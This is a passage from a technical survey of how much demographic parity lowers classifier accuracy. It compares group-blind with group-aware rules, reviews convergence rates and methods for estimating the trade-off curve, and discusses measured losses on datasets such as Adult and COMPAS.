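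The example is a simplified version of one by Lipton and colleagues. They simulated 2,000 job applicants. Women averaged five years of work experience and men eleven, and women tended to have longer hair. Past hiring had depended only on experience. They applied an existing method that uses sex during training but produces a group-blind classifier. The classifier hired women at 105% of the men's rate, but rejected several women with more than twelve years of experience because of their short hair, and accepted some less experienced men with long hair.

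They found a milder version of this in records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme in computer science. Men's and women's admission rates were within one percentage point, so they introduced a bias by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. The features predicted sex only slightly better than chance. In reducing the disparity, the group-blind method rejected 43 students whom the unconstrained model would have admitted. Five were women, all with features more typical of male applicants.

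Lipton and colleagues also compared this group-blind method with separate thresholds for men and women. The unconstrained model admitted women at 71.4% of the men's rate, and the group-blind method could raise this to at most 77.6%. Separate thresholds raised it to 78.3% with the same accuracy, and to about 100% when accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

These results show that the side effect occurs in practice, but they overstate how much worse a classifier must perform without group membership. The group-blind method optimises an approximation to the disparity, so part of its shortfall comes from the algorithm. For example, on a public dataset of credit card defaults, it lowered accuracy from 82% to 74% and slightly widened the gap in acceptance rates. An optimal group-blind rule would not do this, because keeping the original decisions would be better on both measures.

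Lipton and colleagues prove a result that holds for any algorithm. If a group-blind rule and an optimal group-aware rule accept the same share of each group, the group-aware rule is at least as accurate, and it is strictly more accurate unless the two make the same decisions. This follows because separate thresholds select the highest scores within each group, as shown earlier.

### Two possible baselines

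The cost of parity is an excess over the Bayes risk, but a group-blind lender has two Bayes risks to choose from. The group-aware one, R*_aware, belongs to the best classifier that may use x and the group. The group-blind one, R*_blind, belongs to the best classifier that may use only x, and it is at least as high. If R_blind,0 is the lowest risk of a group-blind classifier under exact parity, then

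R_blind,0 − R*_aware = [R_blind,0 − R*_blind] + [R*_blind − R*_aware].

The first bracket is the accuracy a group-blind lender loses by satisfying parity, and the second is the accuracy a lender loses by being group-blind when parity is not required. In the hair-length example the second bracket is zero, because sex gives no further information about an applicant's score once the employer knows their skill.

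The choice of baseline matters when group membership helps to predict the label. In the earlier example, the lender that knows only group membership has scores of 0.6 in group 1 and 0.4 in group 0, and parity raises its risk from 40% to 50%. A group-blind lender in the same population sees a score of 0.5 for everyone, so its lowest possible risk is 50% with or without parity. Measured against each lender's own baseline, the accuracy cost of parity is therefore ten percentage points for the group-aware lender and zero for the group-blind one. Both lenders make equally many mistakes under parity, and the group-blind lender's cost is lower only because its risk was already 50% without parity.

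Papers differ on whether the baseline classifier may use group membership. Sharma and colleagues define the Bayes classifier as group-aware, and so do Zeng and colleagues in their main results. Menon and Williamson measure the cost against the best unconstrained classifier on the same features, which is group-blind if the features leave out the group. Chen and colleagues also start from a group-blind Bayes classifier. Costs measured against different baselines aren't directly comparable, even on the same dataset, but the risks under parity are comparable if the features and labels are the same.

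### What optimal group-blind rules have in common

*Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework* (Divol and Gaucher, 2024) shows that the hair-length pattern is typical of optimal group-blind rules. For two groups and suitably continuous distributions, the optimal decision depends on the features only through the score η(x) and a quantity Δ(x) proportional to q(x) − p_1. The best group-blind rule therefore uses an estimate of each person's group.

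Divol and Gaucher also examine whether such a rule can produce justified envy within a group, which happens if someone loses an acceptance under parity while another member of the same group, whom the Bayes classifier would have rejected, gains one. They prove that, if the features never reveal anyone's group with certainty, the optimal rule avoids such envy only when it adds acceptances without removing any, or removes them without adding any. In the hair-length example, with hair at 90% and 10%, the employer only adds acceptances. At 70% and 30%, it also removes some, and a high-skill woman with short hair can envy a low-skill woman with long hair.

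For predictions of a number, such as a salary, the result is stronger because it covers every rule that satisfies parity, not just the best one. Suppose a group-blind rule kept the original order of predictions within each group and gave both groups the same distribution. One could then convert the new predictions back to the original ones, separately for men and for women. The two conversions would have to agree, because people with any given features may be of either sex, so the original predictions would already have had the same distribution in both groups. A group-blind correction must therefore change the order of some people within a group, unless the unconstrained predictions already satisfy parity.

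A lender that may use group membership can compute one parity-adjusted score and apply whatever threshold suits the relative costs of its errors. Divol and Gaucher prove that this works for a group-blind lender only if the problem is "nested", meaning that anyone the optimal rule rejects under a lenient standard is also rejected under a stricter one. Some problems are not nested, because a stricter standard can come with a smaller correction for group membership, which can outweigh the stricter standard for people whose features point strongly to the favoured group.

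A lender that guesses each applicant's group and then applies the group-aware rule will generally fail to achieve parity, as Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026) point out in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*. In the hair-length example, an employer that treated everyone with long hair as a woman would accept two thirds of the low-skill people with long hair. This would leave a gap between men's and women's acceptance rates of about 7 percentage points when 90% of women and 10% of men have long hair, and 20 points when 70% and 30% do. The correct rule makes a larger adjustment to allow for the wrong guesses.

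Generali Lince and colleagues treat the group-aware and group-blind cases as the two ends of one problem, with a case in between where the features include a noisy record of group membership. They also extend the regression theory to partial parity, where the result depends on how one measures the remaining unfairness. With a squared Wasserstein distance, the correction is a smooth compromise across the whole population, while with total variation, which counts how many people receive unequal predictions, it enforces parity for some people and leaves the predictions for others unchanged. For classification with more than two classes, Zhang and colleagues give two group-blind methods, one applied during training and one afterwards, and prove that both converge to the optimal trade-off curve as the amount of data grows.

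### The case for blindness

The risk R counts only wrong decisions, but a defender of group-blind rules can argue that the grounds for a decision matter too. Under the group-aware rule in the example, a low-skill woman has a two-thirds chance of acceptance, while a low-skill man with an identical application has none. A group-blind rule gives two people with the same features the same chance, whatever their sex. It also doesn't require applicants to disclose their group or the employer to store it.

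There is also a legal argument for group-blind training. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the US Supreme Court ruled against a city that had discarded the results of a promotion exam because of their racial pattern, but the Court left employers free to consider fairness when they design a test. Lipton and colleagues acknowledge that group-blind training fits this idea of considering fairness in advance. They add that separate thresholds for each group may look like discrimination in some settings, though they regard the legal status of such formal differences in treatment as debated.

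The strength of this reply depends on how much the features reveal about group membership. If they reveal it completely, a group-blind classifier can reproduce any group-aware one, and Lipton and colleagues argue that it should then be just as legally suspect. Divol and Gaucher describe the optimal rule as indirectly implementing disparate treatment even when the features reveal the group only partly. The survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) notes more generally that correlated features, such as location, can still act as proxies for the protected attribute after it is removed.

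Group-blind parity also gives employers an incentive to collect such proxies. In the example, an employer that starts recording hair length reduces the accuracy it loses to parity from 0.10 to about 0.054, although hair length is irrelevant to the job. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) warns that methods of this kind may, through the incentives they create, amplify the injustices they are supposed to correct.

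An employer could avoid the problem by using only features that matter for the job. It would then treat equally skilled people alike without using sex or a stand-in for it, which is the most morally appealing version of blindness. But in the example, skill is the only such feature, and parity would force the employer to accept everyone. Its risk would be 40%, compared with 35% under separate thresholds.

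## What finite data add, and how the cost is estimated

The formulas so far assume that the lender knows every applicant's true score. A real lender has to estimate the scores and the thresholds from past loans, which adds errors on top of C(δ) and can push the disparity past the tolerance.

### An excess risk that charges for disparity

As the two-score example showed, a classifier that exceeds the tolerance can have a lower risk than the parity-optimal one. In the uniform example with a tolerance of 0.05, using thresholds of 0.56 and 0.44 instead of the optimal 0.58 and 0.42 lowers the risk by 0.0035 but raises the disparity to 0.10.

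Zeng and colleagues therefore add a charge for disparity. For D > 0, they define the fairness-aware excess risk of a classifier f as

d_E(f) = R(f) − R_δ + t · [disparity(f) − δ],

where R_δ is the lowest risk at tolerance δ and t is the price of disparity at that tolerance. Here t is 0.08, so the extra five points of disparity cost 0.004 and d_E is 0.0005. The measure is never negative, because the parity-optimal classifier minimises risk plus t times disparity. It also equals

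d_E(f) = E[2|η − θ_a| · |f − f_δ|],

where f_δ is the parity-optimal classifier. A wrong decision therefore counts in proportion to the distance between the applicant's score and the group's threshold under parity, whereas ordinary excess risk uses the distance from 1/2. If the Bayes classifier already meets the tolerance, t is zero and the two measures coincide.

The charge becomes a credit when the disparity is below the tolerance.

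| Thresholds (group 1, group 0) | Disparity | R(f) − R_δ | Charge for disparity | d_E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56, 0.44 | 0.10 | −0.0035 | 0.0040 | 0.0005 |
| 0.58, 0.42 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.60, 0.40 | 0 | 0.0045 | −0.0040 | 0.0005 |

A lender in the last row makes 4.5 more errors per 1,000 applicants than the tolerance requires, which is nine times the value of d_E. Hou and Zhang (2024), in *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification*, criticise d_E for this reason. Among classifiers that meet the tolerance, d_E never exceeds the ordinary excess risk, so it can understate how hard the problem is.

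### How fast the loss shrinks with more data

Zeng and colleagues ask how small a d_E any learning method can guarantee from n past loans, whatever the population. The answer, called the minimax rate, depends on which populations are possible. They make these assumptions:

- The lender sees d continuous features, and the score in each group is a smooth function of them. The smoothness β is 1 if the score has a bounded slope, and higher if its derivatives are also well behaved.
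- The density of the features has positive upper and lower bounds wherever applicants occur, so no type of applicant is too rare to learn about.
- The share of people whose scores lie within ε of their group's threshold shrinks like ε^γ. If the scores have an ordinary positive density at the thresholds, γ is 1. A higher γ means fewer borderline applicants.
- The product γβ is at most d.

Up to a constant factor, the minimax rate is then

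n^(−(γ+1)β/(2β+d)) + n^(−(γ+1)/(2γ)).

The first term comes from estimating the scores and is the same as in classification without a fairness constraint. The second comes from estimating the thresholds and disappears if the Bayes classifier already meets the tolerance. It also disappears if many people share a score at the boundary, because the disparity then jumps past δ at a single value of t, which is easy to locate.

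When few applicants score near the thresholds, small errors in the scores rarely change decisions. But the thresholds are then hard to estimate from the data, because moving them barely changes the acceptance rates.

With γ = 1, the threshold term is 1/n and always shrinks faster than the score term. The threshold term dominates only if γ is above 1 + d/(2β), so in most ordinary problems parity makes learning no slower by this measure. An exception is a problem with six features, β = 1 and γ = 5, where ten times as much data divides the score term by 5.6 but the threshold term by only 4.

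The theorem needs both an upper and a lower bound on the share of borderline people, and the lower bound in the paper needs a correction. The paper gives it the exponent 1/γ. For γ above 1, this contradicts the upper bound, and it would rule out every case in which the threshold term dominates. The stated rate follows if the exponent is γ.

Zeng and colleagues also give a method, FairBayes-DDP+, that attains the rate. It estimates each applicant's score from similar past applicants in the same group, then picks the t that brings the disparity in the data down to δ. It treats scores very close to a threshold as ties and randomises among them. With high probability, the true disparity exceeds δ by at most a term of order 1/√n.

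The tests used simulated populations with two groups of equal size and two features. The paper's formulas imply that exact parity lowers accuracy by 0.036 in this population. The table gives averages over 1,000 repetitions with a tolerance of zero.

| Sample size | d_E | Disparity |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.041 | 0.066 |
| 400 | 0.018 | 0.035 |
| 1,600 | 0.006 | 0.020 |
| 12,800 | 0.002 | 0.010 |

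With 100 past loans, limited data reduces accuracy more than demographic parity does, but with 12,800 the reduction from limited data is about a twentieth of the reduction from parity.

### Guaranteeing the tolerance

If a method reduces the measured disparity only to the tolerance δ, the true disparity will exceed δ on many samples. Hou and Zhang require the classifier to stay within the tolerance with a chosen probability, such as 95%, for any population and sample size. Their method estimates the scores on one part of the data, then uses the other part to find the smallest correction t that brings the measured disparity down to δ − ε. The margin ε allows for sampling error in the acceptance rates and shrinks like 1/√n.

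The margin in Hou and Zhang's theorem is far too large to use in practice. For demographic parity with a tolerance of 0.10 and 95% confidence, it would require about 57 million people in each group. Hou and Zhang say they did not look for the smallest valid margin, and they use a much smaller one in their experiments.

Under smoothness and margin conditions similar to those above, they bound the ordinary excess risk over the best classifier within the tolerance. For a group-aware lender under demographic parity, the bound is, up to constants and logarithms,

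t · n^(−1/2) + n^(−(γ+1)β/(2β+d)).

The new term grows with t, the size of the threshold correction. Since t is the slope of the trade-off curve, aiming for a disparity ε below the tolerance raises the risk by about t times ε. In the uniform example with a tolerance of 0.05, a margin of 0.02 adds about 0.0017 to the risk. Zeng and colleagues' measure does not show this increase because it includes an equal offset for the unused disparity.

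The new term can also remove fast rates, meaning rates at which the excess risk shrinks faster than 1/√n. Without a fairness constraint, these occur if 2γβ is greater than d. With one feature and β = γ = 1, for example, the excess risk shrinks like n^(−2/3), so a thousand times as much data divides it by 100. If the lender must also guarantee a binding tolerance, the bound on the excess risk shrinks only like n^(−1/2), and the same increase in data divides it by about 32. Hou and Zhang have not proved that this slower rate is unavoidable for a group-aware lender. Their lower bound for that case lacks the new term, though they conjecture that it belongs there.

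*Fairness-aware Bayes optimal functional classification* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to features that are whole curves, such as a measurement recorded over time. Its bound also combines the fairness-aware excess risk with a term of order t/√n for missing the target disparity.

### What group-blindness adds

A group-blind lender also has to estimate q(x), the probability that someone with features x belongs to group 1. If β_A is the smoothness of q, Hou and Zhang's bound for demographic parity gains the term

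[t · n^(−β_A/(2β_A+d))]^(1+γ).

The correction t can also be much larger for a group-blind lender. A group-aware lender's t never exceeds the smaller group's share of the population, but a group-blind lender's t can be of order 1/δ when the features reveal little about group membership. Accepting one more person then hardly changes the disparity, so t must be large to change any decisions.

Hou and Zhang prove matching lower bounds for group-blind rules under equal opportunity, but not under demographic parity. In the worst populations, their lower bound on the loss is of order 1/(δ√n), capped at a constant, where δ is the tolerance and n is the number of records. Ignoring constants, with 10,000 records the bound is 0.2 at a tolerance of 0.05 and 1 at a tolerance of 0.01, where no method can guarantee useful predictions.

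Their simulations, also for equal opportunity, used five features, 1,000 records for the scores and 1,000 for the correction.

| | Tolerance | Error of learned classifier | Lowest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group-aware | 0.20 | 17.0% | 15.5% |
| Group-aware | 0.08 | 18.3% | 16.1% |
| Group-blind | 0.20 | 25.3% | 21.7% |
| Group-blind | 0.08 | 31.2% | 26.3% |

Tightening the tolerance widens the gap between the learned and the best classifier from 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points for group-aware rules, and from 3.6 to 4.9 for group-blind ones. Some of this gap comes from the safety margin. A plug-in rule without a margin, from Zeng and colleagues' other 2024 paper, had an error of only 27.2% in the group-blind case at a tolerance of 0.08, but its disparity averaged 0.097 and exceeded 0.20 in about one run in twenty. The 95th percentile of disparity for Hou and Zhang's method was 0.091,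 slightly above the tolerance because they had shrunk the margin.

### Estimating the trade-off curve from soft labels

A lender may want to know what parity would cost before it trains any classifier. As with the Bayes risk, it needs only a list of scores for this, plus each person's group. Sharma and colleagues call the scores soft labels, because they are probabilities in place of recorded zeros and ones. Their method has four steps:

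1. Split the list at random into two parts. Use the first to estimate the group shares p_a and the average score.
2. For a given t, compute the two groups' thresholds from t and the group shares, and cap them at 0 and 1.
3. On the second part, find the share of each group above its threshold. The difference is the estimated disparity. To estimate the risk, add up 1 − 2c for everyone above the threshold, where c is the person's soft label, divide by the number of people in this part, and add the average score from step 1.
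4. Start at t = 0, which gives the Bayes risk. If the disparity is too large, search for a suitable t by bisection, and record the risk and disparity at every t along the way.

The recorded points trace the curve, most densely near the target disparity. (The published pseudocode has the two bisection updates the wrong way round.)

Sharma and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the true values, and give sample sizes sufficient for a chosen precision. Estimating the risk to within e with probability 1 − ν requires (18/e²) log(6/ν) people for the second part and on the order of (t²L²/e²) log(1/ν) for the first, where L is the highest density of scores in either group. A larger correction therefore takes more data to estimate.

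For a precision of one percentage point with 95% confidence, the formula gives about 860,000 people in the second part alone. The number is this large because the formula holds for every population, and most need far fewer. In the uniform example, a normal approximation gives about 6,000 in each part. The cost of parity is even easier to estimate, because it is the difference between two risks measured on the same people and much of the sampling error cancels. With 6,000 people in the second part, the estimated cost would usually be within 0.001 of the true 0.0125.

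These guarantees hold for a value of t chosen in advance. With bisection, each t depends on the data, so the guarantees don't automatically apply to the whole curve. Sharma and colleagues suggest either using a fixed grid of values, which makes the errors simple to control, or proving a bound that holds for all t at once.

### Tests against four other methods

Sharma and colleagues compared their curve with those of four other methods, averaged over five runs. Exp-Grad trains a series of classifiers on reweighted data. OxonFair adjusts the thresholds of a trained model on validation data. Fairret adds a smooth penalty for unfairness to the training objective. MIFPO, short for Model-Independent Fairness-Performance Optimization, computes a trade-off curve directly from scores, without training a fair classifier.

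The soft labels came from three sources. The first was synthetic data with 100 Gaussian features, for which the true scores could be calculated. The second was CIFAR-10H, a set of images each labelled by about 50 people, where the soft label is the share of people who chose a class. Since no standard fairness dataset comes with soft labels, the ten image classes were grouped in two ways, such as animals against artefacts and odd against even class numbers. One grouping served as the label and the other as the protected group. The third source was Adult, a census dataset on income, with scores from a logistic regression.

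Sharma and colleagues' curve lay below those of Exp-Grad, OxonFair and Fairret on all three datasets and varied least between runs. Some of the other methods stayed above the estimated Bayes risk even without a fairness constraint, which they interpret as a possible sign of overfitting.

MIFPO was the exception, with an even lower curve in almost every comparison for demographic parity, although it used the same soft labels. According to Sharma and colleagues, MIFPO solves a substitute problem whose solution is a lower bound on any trade-off curve for the data, but the bound is not guaranteed to be tight. A lender that compared its classifier with this curve could find a large gap that no classifier could close.

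The synthetic data favour this explanation. With exact scores, Sharma and colleagues' estimate converges to the true curve, which no classifier can beat. The comparison on Adult is inconclusive because both curves depend on logistic regression scores that may be wrong. A curve below those of trained classifiers is not necessarily correct, since overconfident scores would also produce one.

### When the scores are miscalibrated

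Scores are calibrated if, among people with a score of 0.7, 70% have a positive label, and likewise for every other score. Miscalibration doesn't affect the disparity estimate, which depends only on how many people score above each threshold. But it can bias the risk estimate, which treats each score as the true probability of a positive label.

The table shows what the method would report for exact parity in the uniform example, given unlimited data but distorted scores.

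| Scores the lender uses | Estimated Bayes risk | Estimated cost of parity |
|---|---|---|
| True scores | 0.288 | 0.0125 |
| 20% too far from 1/2, capped at 0 and 1 | 0.250 | 0.0150 |
| Half as far from 1/2 as they should be | 0.394 | 0.0063 |
| 0.1 too low in group 0, capped at 0 | 0.272 | 0.0281 |
| 0.1 too high in group 0 | 0.294 | 0.0031 |

Overconfident scores understate the chance of error for each applicant, which makes the whole estimated curve too low. They also overstate how much accuracy the lender loses when it reverses a decision, which makes the estimated cost of parity too high. Underconfident scores have the opposite effects.

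Errors that differ between groups matter more. A shift of 0.1 in one group's scores can more than double the estimated cost or cut it to a quarter, because it creates or hides a gap in acceptance rates at a threshold of 1/2. It also leads the lender to choose the wrong thresholds. If group 0's scores are 0.1 too low, the lender still reaches parity, but with thresholds that correspond to true scores of 0.65 and 0.45. Because these do not average 1/2, parity adds 0.0156 to the Bayes risk, which is more than the minimum of 0.0125 but less than the estimate of 0.0281.

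Random noise in the soft labels biases the curve downwards even if it averages to zero for each person. If people in general split evenly on an image, the vote among 50 labellers will rarely be exactly 25 to 25, and the method will treat the majority as informative. Its estimate of the chance of error will average about 0.44 instead of 0.5. This bias affects CIFAR-10H. The votes there also violate the assumption that scores are continuously distributed, since 50 votes can produce only 51 different values.

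Sharma and colleagues leave corrections for noisy scores to future work, although they already exist for the ordinary Bayes risk when the distortion preserves the ranking of scores. A lender can check calibration on held-out loans, separately for each group and especially between 1/2 and the new thresholds, where parity changes decisions. Recalibrating each group's scores removes systematic errors but doesn't restore information that the model didn't use. After recalibration, the curve describes the best classifier that uses only the model's scores and the group. The accuracy cost of parity could be higher or lower for a lender that used all the features.

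## What has been measured on real data

Most measurements of how much demographic parity lowers accuracy come from a few public datasets. Adult contains records of 48,842 people from the 1994 US census, and the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. ACSIncome has the same kind of task and uses newer census data on about 1.66 million people. COMPAS covers defendants in Broward County, Florida, and the label is whether they reoffended within two years. The law school data pair test scores and grades with admission decisions. German credit labels 1,000 loan applicants as good or bad risks. On the first four datasets, exact or nearly exact parity has typically lowered accuracy by between a third of a percentage point and two points.

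### Accuracy before and after parity

Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, report accuracy and disparity before and after correction. They trained a three-layer neural network on COMPAS and on a five-group version of ACSIncome, then adjusted its decisions with several post-processing methods. One of these, by Xian and Zhao, targeted only demographic parity, with a tolerance of 0.05. It lowered accuracy by about one percentage point on each dataset, averaged over 50 runs. They report accuracies to only two decimal places, so the actual average drop could be anywhere from almost zero to almost two points.

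In 2022, Zeng and colleagues tested exact parity on Adult, COMPAS and the law school data. Their method, FairBayes, estimates the scores with a neural network and then searches for the two thresholds. Their tables leave out the unconstrained network, so the table below substitutes the most accurate of the competing methods that removed only part of the disparity.

| Study | Dataset and groups | Comparison: accuracy (disparity) | Under parity: accuracy (disparity) | Loss in points |
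|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and Dobriban | COMPAS, two groups | 68% (0.28) | 67% (0.06) | about 1 |
| Jiang and Dobriban | ACSIncome, five groups | 79% (0.25) | 78% (0.06) | about 1 |
| Zeng and colleagues | Adult, men and women | 84.8% (0.110) | 83.2% (0.003) | 1.6 |
| Zeng and colleagues | COMPAS, white and non-white | 67.2% (0.217) | 65.1% (0.007) | 2.1 |
| Zeng and colleagues | Law school, white and non-white | 79.0% (0.070) | 78.7% (0.001) | 0.3 |

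The last three losses are rough estimates because the competing methods were trained differently. On Adult, FairBayes reached 84.9% accuracy when it enforced equal opportunity instead of parity. The same network should do at least as well without any constraint, so exact parity probably reduced its accuracy by at least 1.7 points.

Two other studies from this period show their real-data results as curves, without tables of accuracy. In 2023, Xian and colleagues applied their barycenter method to Adult, ACSIncome, crime rates in 1,994 US communities and 393,423 online biographies. The biography task was to predict which of 28 occupations a person had, from features that the language model BERT had extracted from the text. The method controlled disparity almost exactly where data were plentiful. Some disparity remained in the tasks with more groups and classes, which they attributed mainly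 to a shortage of data. For the communities, they had only 698 examples to fit the correction for four groups.

In 2024, Zeng and colleagues compared nine methods over 50 random splits of each dataset. The three that adjust a trained model's output performed about equally well. The theory predicts this, since all three estimate the same parity-optimal classifier.

Newer models have not made the results easier to compare. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* uses TARTE, a foundation model pretrained on tables, to extract features from Adult and COMPAS. A small network classifies from these features, and the paper's method trains it so that later changes to the thresholds lose less accuracy. The paper summarises each trade-off curve by its hypervolume, the area between the curve and a deliberately poor reference point, after rescaling both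 axes to the best and worst results in the comparison. On Adult, the method scored 0.80 and FairBayes scored 0.79. On COMPAS, the scores were 0.82 and 0.76, but the difference in the median run was only 0.002. Because of the rescaling, these scores cannot be converted into points of accuracy.

A method can beat FairBayes, despite its optimal thresholds, by learning better scores. Such a gain leaves C(δ) as it was.

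### How the losses compare with the formulas

Testing the formulas directly requires the true scores, which are available only in simulations. Zeng and colleagues simulated two groups that made up 70% and 30% of the population, with base rates of 70% and 40% and ten normally distributed features. They trained on 20,000 people and tested on 5,000, and repeated this 100 times.

| Disparity allowed | Accuracy from the formula | Average measured accuracy |
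|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 78.2% | 78.1% |
| 0.20 | 77.2% | 77.0% |
| 0.10 | 75.5% | 75.5% |
| 0 | 73.5% | 73.5% |

The successive losses from the formula are 1.0, 1.7 and 2.0 points, so they grow as the tolerance tightens, as convexity requires.

Further simulations used base rates drawn at random between 0 and 1 for each group. With three groups, exact parity lowered the best possible accuracy from 87.4% to 61.5%, and with five groups from 83.1% to 66.5%. The measured accuracies were within 0.1 points of these values. A lender whose groups have very different base rates therefore can't count on losses as small as the point or two seen on the benchmark datasets.

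Real data allow only indirect checks. In Adult, about 30% of men and 11% of women earn more than $50,000, and women make up a third of the sample. If the labels were noiseless, exact parity would add 0.33 × 0.19, or about 6 points of error, but the measured loss is roughly a quarter of that. In COMPAS, about 52% of African-American defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, and white defendants make up 40% of the two groups combined. The same calculation gives about 5 points, against a measured loss of one or two. Both datasets behave like the uniform example, where most of the decisions that parity changes are uncertain ones.

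The base-rate gap also predicts the disparity poorly on COMPAS. The gap is about 0.13, but Jiang and Dobriban's neural network had a disparity of 0.28. The disparity can exceed the gap when many scores lie close to 1/2, as in Menon and Williamson's smooth example.

The squared rule for small disparities gives another rough check. If removing 0.22 of a disparity of 0.28 lowers accuracy by one point, removing all of it should lower accuracy by (0.28/0.22)² ≈ 1.6 points. This is somewhat below the table's 2.1 points for exact parity, but the groups differ and the one-point figure is rounded.

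On Adult, a fairly small loss in accuracy can go with quite different thresholds for women and men. Suppose exact parity lowers accuracy by 1.7 points and the unconstrained model has a disparity of 0.17, just above the widest tolerance that Zeng and colleagues tried in 2024. Since the trade-off curve is convex, its slope t at exact parity is then at least 0.017/0.17 = 0.10. Women are a third of the sample, so the formulas give a threshold of at most about 0.35 for women and at least about 0.57 for men.

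### Different tasks under the same name

Much of the disagreement between published figures comes from differences in the data. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) uses a version of COMPAS with 5,050 defendants. *Projected Boosting with Fairness Constraints* (2026) uses one with 5,278 and compares African-American with white defendants. *Privacy Cost as Equity Input* (2026) uses one with 6,172 and compares African-American defendants with everyone else. The choice of defendants and comparison groups changes the base rates and group sizes, and therefore how much demographic parity reduces accuracy.

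The label can also differ between papers. In ACSIncome, *Privacy Cost as Equity Input* keeps the cut-off at $50,000, but *Where to Intervene?* moves it to the median, about $38,000, which makes the two classes equally common.

When positive labels are rare, a classifier can satisfy parity with little loss of accuracy by accepting almost nobody. In the Adult dataset, a rule that rejects everyone is right about 76% of the time and has no disparity, so parity can lower accuracy by at most about nine points, however different men and women are. If the income cut-off were at the median, rejecting everyone would be right only half the time and would lose far more accuracy.

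The 76% accuracy from rejecting everyone is also a useful baseline for judging methods. In the 2022 experiments on Adult, adversarial training, in which a second network is trained to predict the group from the classifier's output, reached 78.4% accuracy with a disparity of 0.072. That is only about two percentage points more accurate than rejecting everyone, which has zero disparity.

Synthetic benchmarks need even more care. *Where to Intervene?* adjusted the settings of a data generator until the fairness metrics showed strong bias. This is reasonable for comparing methods, but the cost of parity on such data is weak evidence of its cost elsewhere.

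### Tolerances, baselines and criteria

Two studies can measure the same trade-off curve correctly and report quite different accuracy losses if they stop at different levels of disparity. If the original disparity is 0.25 and the squared rule holds, a study that stops at 0.05 will report a loss about a third smaller than one that goes to zero (1 − 0.8² = 0.36). In the simulation above, tightening the tolerance from 0.30 to 0.10 lowered accuracy by 2.7 points, and tightening it further to zero lowered accuracy by another 2.0.

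The choice of baseline matters as much. A parity method that uses a better network can match the accuracy of a mediocre unconstrained model, which makes it look as if parity doesn't reduce accuracy. For example, *Expressive Score-Based Priors for Distribution Matching with Geometry-Preserving Regularization* (2025) reports nearly zero disparity on Adult "while maintaining accuracy". The method learns a description of each person that carries little information about sex, and the paper compares it mainly with other methods of this type. Its gains over those methods may be real, but matching one unconstrained classifier doesn't show that parity involves no loss of accuracy relative to the best one.

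Poor methods exaggerate the cost instead. Zeng and colleagues trace several failures to algorithm design. One method, which adds a smoothed estimate of disparity to the training objective, lost accuracy suddenly as disparity approached zero, possibly because its smooth approximation of the absolute value works badly there. Another generated extra positive examples for the disadvantaged group, but in the wrong proportions, and lost more accuracy than Zeng and colleagues' own resampling method at every level of disparity. A third equalised the share of positive labels across groups in the training data but still failed to reach parity, because a model trained on balanced labels doesn't necessarily make balanced decisions.

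Studies also differ in whether the model takes group membership as an input. *Privacy Cost as Equity Input* removes sex and race from the features, while FairBayes fits a separate score for each group. Their accuracy losses are therefore measured against different Bayes risks.

Some papers that report a large loss of accuracy from fairness constraints impose several criteria at once. When Jiang and Dobriban required acceptance rates, both error rates and precision (the share of accepted people with a positive label) to be nearly equal across groups, accuracy fell from 68% to 61% on COMPAS and from 79% to 69% on ACSIncome. Even an oracle that chose its corrections using the test data reached only 62% and 69%, so the methods do not explain the loss. In a second experiment on ACSIncome, they dropped demographic parity and imposed three other criteria, including equal precision, with a tolerance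 of 0.10. Accuracy fell to 57%, and the disparity in acceptance rates doubled from 0.24 to 0.48.

### Test samples too small for a one-point loss

The last column gives the approximate 95% margin of error for a single measured accuracy, assuming a study holds back 30% of each dataset for testing and the true accuracies are 75%, 68%, 85% and 79%.

| Dataset | People | Test cases | Margin in points |
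|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 1,000 | 300 | ±4.9 |
| COMPAS | 5,278 | 1,583 | ±2.3 |
| Adult | 48,842 | 14,653 | ±0.6 |
| ACSIncome | 1,664,500 | 499,350 | ±0.1 |

Comparing two classifiers on the same test cases reduces the margin of error, because only the people whose decisions changed can affect the difference in accuracy. But closing a disparity of 0.28 between groups of equal size changes 14% of decisions, which leaves a margin of about 1.8 points on the COMPAS test set. Reducing it to one point would take about 5,400 test cases, more than the whole dataset contains. The margin is even wider on German credit, so a finding of "no significant loss" there is weak evidence that the loss is small.

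Averaging over many random splits reduces the error from the choice of split, but not the error from sampling only a few thousand people, because every split draws on the same people. The standard deviations that papers report beside their averages describe variation between runs and leave out this sampling error.

Sampling noise also affects measured disparities. With about 1,600 test cases, a classifier that satisfies parity exactly in the population would still show an average disparity of about 0.02. Zeng and colleagues measured 0.030 on COMPAS when they aimed for zero, so most of the remaining disparity may be noise. On Adult, they measured 0.006, and noise alone would produce about 0.005.

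### Is the trade-off negligible in practice?

*Empirical observation of negligible fairness–accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (2021), by Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani, is the best-known evidence that fairness can be improved with little loss of accuracy. They studied programmes in education, mental health, criminal justice and housing safety. In each, a model ranks people or buildings by need, and the agency can help only a fixed number. They measured accuracy as precision among those selected, and defined fairness as equal recall, which means that people in need have the same chance of selection in every group. Choosing a separate cut-off for each group made recall much more equal with hardly any loss of precision.

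Equal recall, a form of equal opportunity, lets a group with more people in need receive more of the places, but demographic parity does not. The uniform example shows how much the two criteria can differ. Suppose the lender can fund only a quarter of all applicants.

| Rule | Accepted in group 1 | Accepted in group 0 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 37.5% | 12.5% | 82.5% |
| Equal recall | 27.2% | 22.8% | 80.8% |
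| Demographic parity | 25% | 25% | 80.0% |

Parity lowers precision by 2.5 points, and equal recall lowers it by 1.7. The example also helps to explain why Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani could find such small losses. With a fixed number of places, the most precise rule applies one cut-off to everyone, here 0.7. The first corrections to that rule swap people with almost the same scores, so the loss starts at zero and grows slowly under both parity and equal recall, as it does with the ordinary error rate. The loss would be hard to detect if the groups' recall was not far apart to begin with, or if many people had scores near the cut-off. Their result makes small losses under parity more plausible in similar programmes, but it can't establish them, since closing the gap in selection rates may take many more swaps than closing the gap in recall.

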